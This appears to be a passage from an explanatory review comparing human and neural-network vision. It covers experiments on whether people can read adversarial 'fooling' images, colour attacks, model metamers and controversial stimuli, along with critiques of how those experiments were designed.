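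Firestone reviewed the 2020 paper for the journal, which published the reviews and the replies from Dujmović and colleagues. One reviewer, evidently Firestone, compares the two measures to two ways of judging a diet. He says a diet clearly isn't useless if 95% of dieters lose some weight, even if the average loss is small. He also argues that the 2019 study was meant only to refute the description of the fooling images as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". Dujmović and colleagues reply that the people who made the images had claimed only that such images *can* exist, and that the 2019 paper also contains stronger phrases, such as "surprisingly universal agreement".

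Both measures are valid, but the average is more useful for a claim about shared perception because it shows how often people and the machine gave the same answer. With 48 labels, they did so one time in ten.

### Matching the machine by elimination

Suppose a network classifies a picture of a round, yellow-brown blob as a bagel, and a person has to choose between "bagel" and "pinwheel" for the same picture. Pinwheels usually have pointed arms and several bright colours, so the person rules that answer out and picks "bagel". This matches the network's answer, but the person may have seen only a blob.

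Zhou and Firestone thought of this problem and used almost the same example. Their second experiment replaced the random label with the machine's second choice, which for this picture was "pretzel". Pretzels are also curved and golden, so colour and roundness no longer settle the answer. The test separates two imaginary observers, one who uses only those two cues and guesses between the remaining labels, and one who clearly sees a bagel:

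| Labels offered | Observer who uses colour and roundness | Observer who sees a bagel |
|---|---|---|
| bagel, pinwheel | 100% | 100% |
| bagel, pretzel | 50% | 100% |
| bagel, pretzel, pinwheel | 50% | 100% |

Across all 48 images, average agreement fell from 74.2% with random alternatives to 61.6% with the machine's second choice. This cut the margin above chance by about half, from 24.2 points to 11.6. Zhou and Firestone took the remaining agreement as evidence that people notice "deeper features" than colour.

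Dujmović and colleagues disagree, because people may find the machine's second choice easy to rule out. The network usually had more than 99% confidence in its first choice, leaving less than 1% for all the other classes combined, so the second-ranked label may look nothing like the picture to a person. "Pretzel" is a good alternative to "bagel", but other pairs may have been much easier to choose between.

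The experiments with 48 labels are also consistent with people ruling out implausible labels. If people narrowed the list to about ten plausible labels and then guessed, they would match the machine 10% of the time, which is the observed rate. They would also average 10% if they recognised four of the 48 images and guessed at random on the rest. The answers to individual images suggest a mixture of the two. Dujmović and colleagues found only one image for which most people chose the machine's label, "chain-link fence", and that image looks like a chain-link fence. For most other images, people spread their answers over many labels. For example, they could rule out "monarch butterfly" for the "projector" image but could not identify it as a projector.

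People still did much better than random guessing. When Dujmović and colleagues ranked the 48 labels for each image by how many people chose them, the machine's label came ninth or tenth on average, whereas random guessing would put it around the middle. People must have seen something in the pictures that fitted the machine's answer, even if it fitted several other answers too.

### Five experiments with different choices and images

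In the first of their own experiments, Dujmović and colleagues showed people ten of the fooling images with four labels for each. One group of 100 people saw the machine's label with three random alternatives, and another 100 saw it with three that shared an obvious feature with the picture. For example, the network called an image with a glowing orange curve a volcano. The similar alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which can also glow bright orange.

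The later experiments changed the images and the attacks that produced them:

| Change | Condition | Agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer choices | random alternatives | 49.8% | 25% |
| | similar-looking alternatives | 28.5% | 25% |
| Image from the same class | image most like the class | above chance | 25% |
| | image least like the class | below chance | 25% |
| Images made to fool different networks | networks trained on ImageNet | about 26% | 10% |
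| | digit networks, regular patterns | 13.5% | 10% |
| | digit networks, static | 10.4% | 10% |
| Static made with gradients | ImageNet networks | at chance | 33.3% |
| Images that fool at least nine of ten networks | random alternatives | above chance | 25% |
| | similar-looking alternatives | slightly below chance | 25% |

The result for similar-looking alternatives is the most relevant to colour. If people had clearly recognised the machine's class, replacing random alternatives with similar-looking ones should hardly have mattered. If people recognise the class in a fraction s of trials and otherwise choose at random among the four labels, they agree with the machine in s + (1 − s)/4 of trials. On this model, s is about 33% with random alternatives but only 5% with similar-looking ones.

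That 5% is probably too low. Dujmović and colleagues chose the alternatives by eye, which the reviewer calls "almost a form of double-dipping", because people had picked labels that suit the picture and other people then agreed with them. If "table lamp" fits the orange curve better than "volcano" does, people may reject the machine's label even though they can see the resemblance. The researchers acknowledge this problem and don't claim that agreement would fall to chance with all 1,000 ImageNet labels. The experiment still shows that people couldn't pick out the machine's class from the picture, while the network chose it with over 99% confidence.

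The choice of image mattered just as much. When the alternatives were random, 75% of people agreed with the network's label "tile roof" for one picture, but agreement was about 17% for another picture with the same label. The researchers had chosen the images by asking 100 other people which of five pictures looked most and least like each class. Low agreement on the worst pictures is therefore unsurprising, but it shows that even when people match the machine on one image, they may not represent the class in the same way. *Humans cannot decipher adversarial images* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2019), an earlier version of the work, found a similar spread without selecting extremes. With ten labels to choose from, agreement on individual fooling images ranged from 5% to 59%.

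People failed most clearly on the static made with gradients. They looked at three such pictures and five real photographs of a class, then chose the picture that the network had assigned to that class. They did no better than chance, either overall or on any single picture. Zhou and Firestone's static came from a different algorithm, and they noted that some of their pictures contained a small central shape. People can therefore guess the machine's label for only some attacks.

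### Whether colour was the cue

Neither team removed the colour from the fooling images or varied it separately, so we can't tell from their experiments how much of the agreement came from colour. People could also have used the shape of the orange curve, or the pattern of red stitches on the "baseball", which would still be visible in grey. Researchers could test this by showing one group the original 48 images and another group greyscale versions, with the same labels. The drop in agreement would measure how much colour had helped.

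An exchange in the reviews shows how easily colour could influence which label people choose. People rarely chose "lesser panda" for an image that the network had put in that class. A reviewer suggested that they didn't know the name, and predicted that more of them would have chosen "red panda", because the image has a red patch in the middle. Dujmović and colleagues answered that this would support their view, since people would be choosing by colour. Someone who had never heard of the animal could still match the word "red" to the patch.

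The teams also disagree about why people fail on some images. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, asks how researchers can know when a difference in behaviour reflects a deep difference in underlying capacities. Zhou and Firestone suggest that some perturbations may be too fine for the eye to see. Dujmović and colleagues reply that this can't explain attacks that visibly change an object's colour. They cite Hosseini and Poovendran's hue shifts, where they say networks rely on features that people see but ignore. The reply is reasonable for large recolourings, though Hosseini and Poovendran never tested whether people still name the objects correctly. It doesn't apply to small colour changes such as the chroma shift, which people often miss.

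### What a fair test of a colour attack needs

Elimination is an even bigger problem with colour attacks, because the attack may add colours typical of the target class. For example, cAdv spread green over a picture to make a classifier answer "golf cart". If the picture shows a car and an experimenter asks whether the machine said "golf cart" or "snowplough", a person who knows that golf carts drive on grass will probably say "golf cart". As with the blue banana and "shark", the answer may show only that the person knows which colours are typical.

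The alternative labels should therefore match the target's typical colours. If the target is "golf cart", "lawn mower" and "croquet ball" would be better alternatives than "snowplough", because photographs of both usually contain grass. People might still prefer "golf cart" for a photograph of a car, because both have wheels and seats. A second group should therefore choose between the same labels for the untinted photograph. If 60% of that group pick "golf cart", only the excess over 60% among people shown the tinted photograph can count as an effect of the attack. Removing photographs whose colour gives away the category, as Elsayed and colleagues did, can't replace this control.

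People also need a chance to name the object freely before they see any labels. In the digit experiment, Zhou and Firestone left the original digit out of the choices, so someone who still saw a 4 had to choose something else. This suited their question of whether people could guess the machine's mistake, but it can't show that anyone stopped seeing a 4. If someone freely named the pictured car a "car", we would know they still recognised it, even if they later chose "golf cart" from a list.

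Finally, the experimenter should ask people what they see, not how a machine would label the image. The wording hardly mattered for the fooling images, where agreement was 10.1% with one question and 10.0% with the other, but those images contained no real object that people could name instead. The recoloured photograph does show a car, so the two questions could easily get different answers. An experimenter could put each question to a separate group. If people answer "golf cart" only when guessing the machine's label, they can predict its mistake but do not see a golf cart themselves.

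## Metamers and other images built to expose differences between models and people

An adversarial attack is a search for a picture that changes a model's answer but not a person's. Researchers can also do the reverse and search for pictures that people can tell apart but a model can't. Two physically different stimuli that produce the same response are called metamers, and vision scientists first studied them in colour.

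### Two lights that look the same

The eye reduces the whole spectrum of a light to the responses of three cone types. Two lights with different spectra therefore look the same if they excite all three types equally. The sensitivities in this example are invented, but they roughly follow the real pattern:

| | Green light | Yellow light | Red light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-wave cones | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
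| Middle-wave cones | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Short-wave cones | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lamp A gives out 10 units of yellow light. Lamp B gives out 5 units of green and 10 of red.

- Long-wave response: 0.9 × 10 = 9 for lamp A, and 0.6 × 5 + 0.6 × 10 = 9 for lamp B
- Middle-wave response: 0.6 × 10 = 6 for lamp A, and 1.0 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 6 for lamp B

Two lamps can look the same yellow even when one gives out no yellow light. In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2025) describe matches like this as the evidence that human colour vision depends on three types of sensor.

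A camera's sensors have different sensitivities from the eye's cones. If a camera's red sensor had sensitivities of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 to the three lights, it would record 5 for lamp A and 10.5 for lamp B. An attacker with the right lamps or paints could in principle change a camera's picture without changing what people see.

An ordinary screen can't show two different colour mixtures that match exactly for a person with all three cone types. Every pixel mixes the same three primary colours, and each mixture produces a different set of cone responses. Two sets of red, green and blue values can still look alike, but only because the difference is below the viewer's threshold. For people who lack one cone type, however, some very different pixel values match exactly.

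### Images that match inside a model

Feather, Durango and colleagues (2019), in *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*, applied the idea to networks that process images and speech. A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activity in a chosen layer of a model as another, physically different image. For example, if a layer adds neighbouring pixel values, pixels of 3 and 5 give the same sum as pixels of 4 and 4. Later layers receive only the sum, so they can't distinguish the two pairs. A classifier has to discard some differences between images, because it should give the same label to a dog facing left and a dog facing right.

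Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, ran a much larger set of experiments. To make a metamer, they gave a photograph to a network and recorded the activity A in one layer. They then gave the network an image of random noise, recorded its activity A′ in the same layer, and used gradients to adjust the noise so as to reduce

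‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

The double bars mean the square root of the summed squares. The search took 24,000 steps and left the network's weights unchanged. The formula doesn't include the photograph's pixels, so the finished image could look like the photograph or be unrecognisable. The researchers kept an image only if the network put it in the same category as the photograph and the activities for the two matched much better than those for random pairs of photographs.

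Metamers and adversarial examples test for opposite failures. An adversarial example shows that a model responds to a difference that doesn't matter to people, while an unrecognisable metamer shows that the model ignores a difference that does. A model can pass either test and still be useless. If a network labelled every picture "dog", no attack could change its output, but it would treat a truck and a dog as the same. Feather and colleagues point out that a model could pass the metamer test by copying its input, without being able to recognise anything.

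Attacks that change only colour test for the failure that adversarial examples reveal, because they target a model's dependence on colours that people can disregard. A model could score perfectly on the metamer test and still be vulnerable to these attacks.

### How well people recognised the metamers

The researchers made metamers of 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories such as bear, clock and oven. Online participants did much the same task as in Geirhos and colleagues' experiments, but saw each image for 300 milliseconds instead of 200. The 12 image experiments had 270 participants in total, usually about 20 in each.

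A metamer passed if participants put it in the same category as the original photograph. They did not have to say whether the two looked identical. That test would have been too strict, because people can tell two pictures apart by details that have nothing to do with naming the object.

Feather and colleagues tested ten standard networks. Five, including AlexNet, VGG-19 and ResNet50, were trained on ImageNet, and the other five on larger datasets. People recognised unaltered photographs nearly 90% of the time or more. Metamers from early layers usually looked much like the originals, and people recognised them too. Recognition was worse for metamers from later layers and close to chance for those from the last layers. The paper shows the rates for individual layers only in graphs.

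Many of the late-layer metamers looked like noise. The researchers checked whether people made consistent mistakes on them, such as taking metamers of cats for dogs. They found no reliable pattern in the answers of 104 people for the late layers of AlexNet and ResNet50, which is unsurprising because the search doesn't aim at any other category. The usual scoring rule counts these answers as label errors even though they show no directional bias.

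Networks trained without labels gave similar results to those trained with labels. Training on restyled images, which makes a network rely more on shape, did not make its metamers more recognisable to people. Relying more on shape also did not protect Kihara and colleagues' networks from hue rotation.

Other networks often couldn't recognise the late-layer metamers either. Across 219 combinations of network and layer, the metamers that other networks recognised best were generally those that people recognised best. Feather and colleagues conclude that much of the mismatch comes from peculiarities of individual networks. Each person's visual system might have similar peculiarities, but nobody can test this directly, because making a person's metamers would require detailed access to that person's brain activity.

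### Adversarial training and metamers

Adversarial training made metamers easier for people to recognise in all five networks the researchers first tested. Training with random noise of the same size did not, so slightly altering the training images isn't enough. But people still recognised late-layer metamers from the adversarially trained networks less well than ordinary photographs. Participants chose from 16 fixed categories, which probably made the metamers seem more recognisable than they were, since a vague shape can be enough to pick "aeroplane" from a short list.

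It is less clear whether networks that resist attacks better also have more recognisable metamers. Across 26 varied networks, the rank correlation between the two was 0.73, but most of this came from the gap between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. With so few networks, the true value could plausibly be from about −0.1 to 0.6, so the result doesn't rule out a moderate link.

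A comparison of two modified versions of AlexNet is more convincing evidence that a network's resistance to attacks doesn't determine how recognisable its metamers are. One version blurred its internal signals before reducing their resolution, which prevents false patterns. The other began with fixed filters modelled on an early visual area of the brain and was trained with random noise in its responses. Both resisted attacks about equally well, but people recognised the blurring network's metamers much more often.

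### Colour in the metamer experiments

The search could change red, green and blue freely, and Feather and colleagues report no test that separated colour from brightness. Metamers from HMAX, an older model, were black and white, while all the others were in colour. HMAX's late-layer metamers were still very hard to recognise, so colour isn't necessary for the failure. But HMAX differs from the other models in too many ways to show what colour contributed.

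Some metamers have unnatural colours, but they usually have damaged outlines and textures too, so the colours may not be why people failed to recognise them. Odd colours can even result from a human-like ability to disregard colour. One of the networks, IPCL, learned to treat versions of a photograph as alike after hue shifts of up to 144 degrees, and sometimes after conversion to grey. If such a network stops representing hue, the search for a metamer doesn't need to restore the original hues. People can also name most everyday objects in false colours, so they could still recognise a metamer with clear shapes and wrong colours.

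A test of colour would start from the photograph instead of noise, hold its luminance fixed, and change its colours as much as possible without changing the activity in the chosen layer. People would then name the objects. If they named them correctly, the network would be insensitive only to colour differences that people don't need for recognising the objects either.

### Metamers from several networks

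If individual networks have their own peculiarities, images that match the responses of several networks at once should be easier to recognise. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, tried this with a search that switched to another network every ten steps. The method resembles Elsayed and colleagues' attack on ten networks, but it is designed to preserve the networks' responses instead of changing their answers.

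The metamers matched activations at layers 20%, 50% and 80% of the way through each network. At the 80% layer, metamers from a single network were usually unrecognisable, but a group of four ordinary convolutional networks and a group of three adversarially trained ones each produced recognisable metamers. A group of four ordinary transformers (networks based on self-attention) did not. Adversarially trained transformers produced images that looked natural but scored poorly for recognisability.

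However, these scores came from classifiers, not people. Feather and colleagues' results give some support for using classifiers in place of people, since people and other networks tended to recognise the same groups of metamers. This substitution is riskiest for the adversarially trained transformers. If classifiers mislabel an image that looks like a normal dog, people may well recognise the dog, and the low score would then reflect a weakness in the classifiers.

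### Metamers guided by human answers

Kamao and colleagues searched for human metamers more directly. Their program starts with a photograph and alters it in a direction defined by an adversarially trained ResNet50. A person then tries to tell the altered picture from the original. The program uses the answers to choose the next alteration and gradually finds how far the picture can change before the person notices.

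To define the directions, the researchers measured how strongly each pair of filters in a layer responded together:

Gᵢⱼ = Σₖ Fᵢₖ Fⱼₖ

Here Fᵢₖ is the response of filter i at position k. Adding over all positions keeps information about texture but discards the location of each part. The researchers used 1,000 photographs to find the three most important patterns of variation in each of three layers. They could alter a picture either way along each pattern, giving 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 directions.

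People were less sensitive to changes based on the early layer than to those based on later ones. Kamao and colleagues take this as a sign that the network matches human vision less well in its early processing. Feather and colleagues found the biggest mismatch in late layers, but the two tests measure different things. An early layer can preserve everything people need to recognise an object and still respond to texture differences that people don't notice. The comparison between layers also depends on how the changes are scaled. Kamao and colleagues scaled the changes in each direction by how much photographs vary along it, which is reasonable but not the only option.

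The early filters receive all three colour channels, so these directions can mix colour with brightness and texture. With directions that changed only chrominance, researchers could use the same method to measure how far the colours of a real photograph can shift before people notice, instead of relying on a formula such as CIEDE2000.

### Images on which two classifiers disagree

Controversial stimuli are images made so that two models give different answers. A person who chooses between those answers agrees with only one of the models. In November 2026, Reznik and colleagues used such images to compare four adversarially trained classifiers with people.

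The researchers made the images with BigGAN, a network that generates pictures from random numbers and a chosen mixture of classes. For each image, they assigned class A to one classifier and class B to the other, and searched for BigGAN inputs that minimised

−ln P₁(A) − ln P₂(B)

P₁ and P₂ are the two classifiers' probabilities. The total is about 0.21 if both are 0.9, but about 4.6 if one is 0.99 and the other 0.01, so the search can reach a low total only if both probabilities are high. BigGAN was trained on photographs, and all the final images contained object-like forms. In earlier work that changed pixels directly, people often couldn't recognise images on which two adversarially trained models disagreed.

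Four classifiers form six pairs, and two of the eight classes, which included lion, race car and indigo bird, can be assigned to each pair in 56 ways. Three images for each combination made 1,008 images (6 × 56 × 3). Sixty people who reported no colour-vision deficiency each judged 168 images, with no time limit. For each image, they chose between the two classes and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. They did not know that the choices came from classifiers.

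| What predicted a person's choice | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Each of the four classifiers, on images built against it | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| The same four, on images built against the others | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 other adversarially trained classifiers, on all images | 67.3% on average |
| One other person | 81.3% on average |
| The majority of the other nine people who saw the image | 85.0% to 86.8% |

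The majority figures are for the images built against each classifier, so people largely agreed about these images even though the classifiers did not. Even when people said they were certain, the four classifiers matched only 48.0% to 52.6% of their choices.

### Why the lowest scores are close to 50%

The selection of images explains much of this. On every image, the two classifiers gave opposite answers and the person had to choose one of them, so each choice matched exactly one classifier and the scores of any pair had to add up to 100%. With equal numbers of images per pair, the average over all four classifiers had to be 50%, however well they matched people on ordinary photographs, and the four scores do average 50.0%.

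The design fixed the average of the four scores at 50%, but individual scores could differ. The researchers' simulations showed that a classifier could have scored about 86% if people's choices had followed its preferences. The other three would then have averaged about (200 − 86) / 3 = 38%. No classifier did significantly better than its rival in any pair, so none of the four stood out as a good match for people. The 50% figure doesn't measure how often such classifiers disagree with people in general.

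The search also targets weaknesses specific to each classifier. The same four classifiers did much better on images built against other models.

The 17 other classifiers give a fairer comparison because the researchers didn't use them to make or choose the images. Their average agreement with a person was just over half as far above the 50% expected from guessing as the agreement between two people. This probably underestimates how often they would agree with people on ordinary photographs, because the researchers chose images that divide classifiers of this kind, and the 17 agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time.

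Reznik and colleagues did not analyse colour separately. Colour could have affected some choices, since a blue patch might lead a classifier to label an image an indigo bird while a person goes by the outline. The images and human answers are public, so other researchers could run the 17 classifiers on grey copies and have new participants judge them too. If the classifiers changed their answers much more often than people did, colour would probably explain part of the mismatch.

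### How far adversarial training brings models closer to people

Adversarial training seems to make models more like people in some ways. It makes metamers more recognisable, and perturbations made with adversarially trained networks change people's answers far more than those made with ordinary networks. Reznik and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, which used simple digits and tiny photographs and found that when an adversarially trained model disagreed with an ordinary one, people tended to agree with the adversarially trained model.

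But a large gap remains between the 17 classifiers and people, and the more resistant classifiers were not noticeably closer to people. Seventeen is too few to rule out a modest relationship between resistance and closeness to people, especially since all of them were among the most resistant available.

Reznik and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because adversarial training teaches a model to keep its answer the same within a small distance of each training photograph, but doesn't directly constrain its answers for images farther away. Many recoloured pictures are well outside that distance. A model can therefore resist small attacks and still depend heavily on colour, as Kihara and colleagues' adversarially trained network did.
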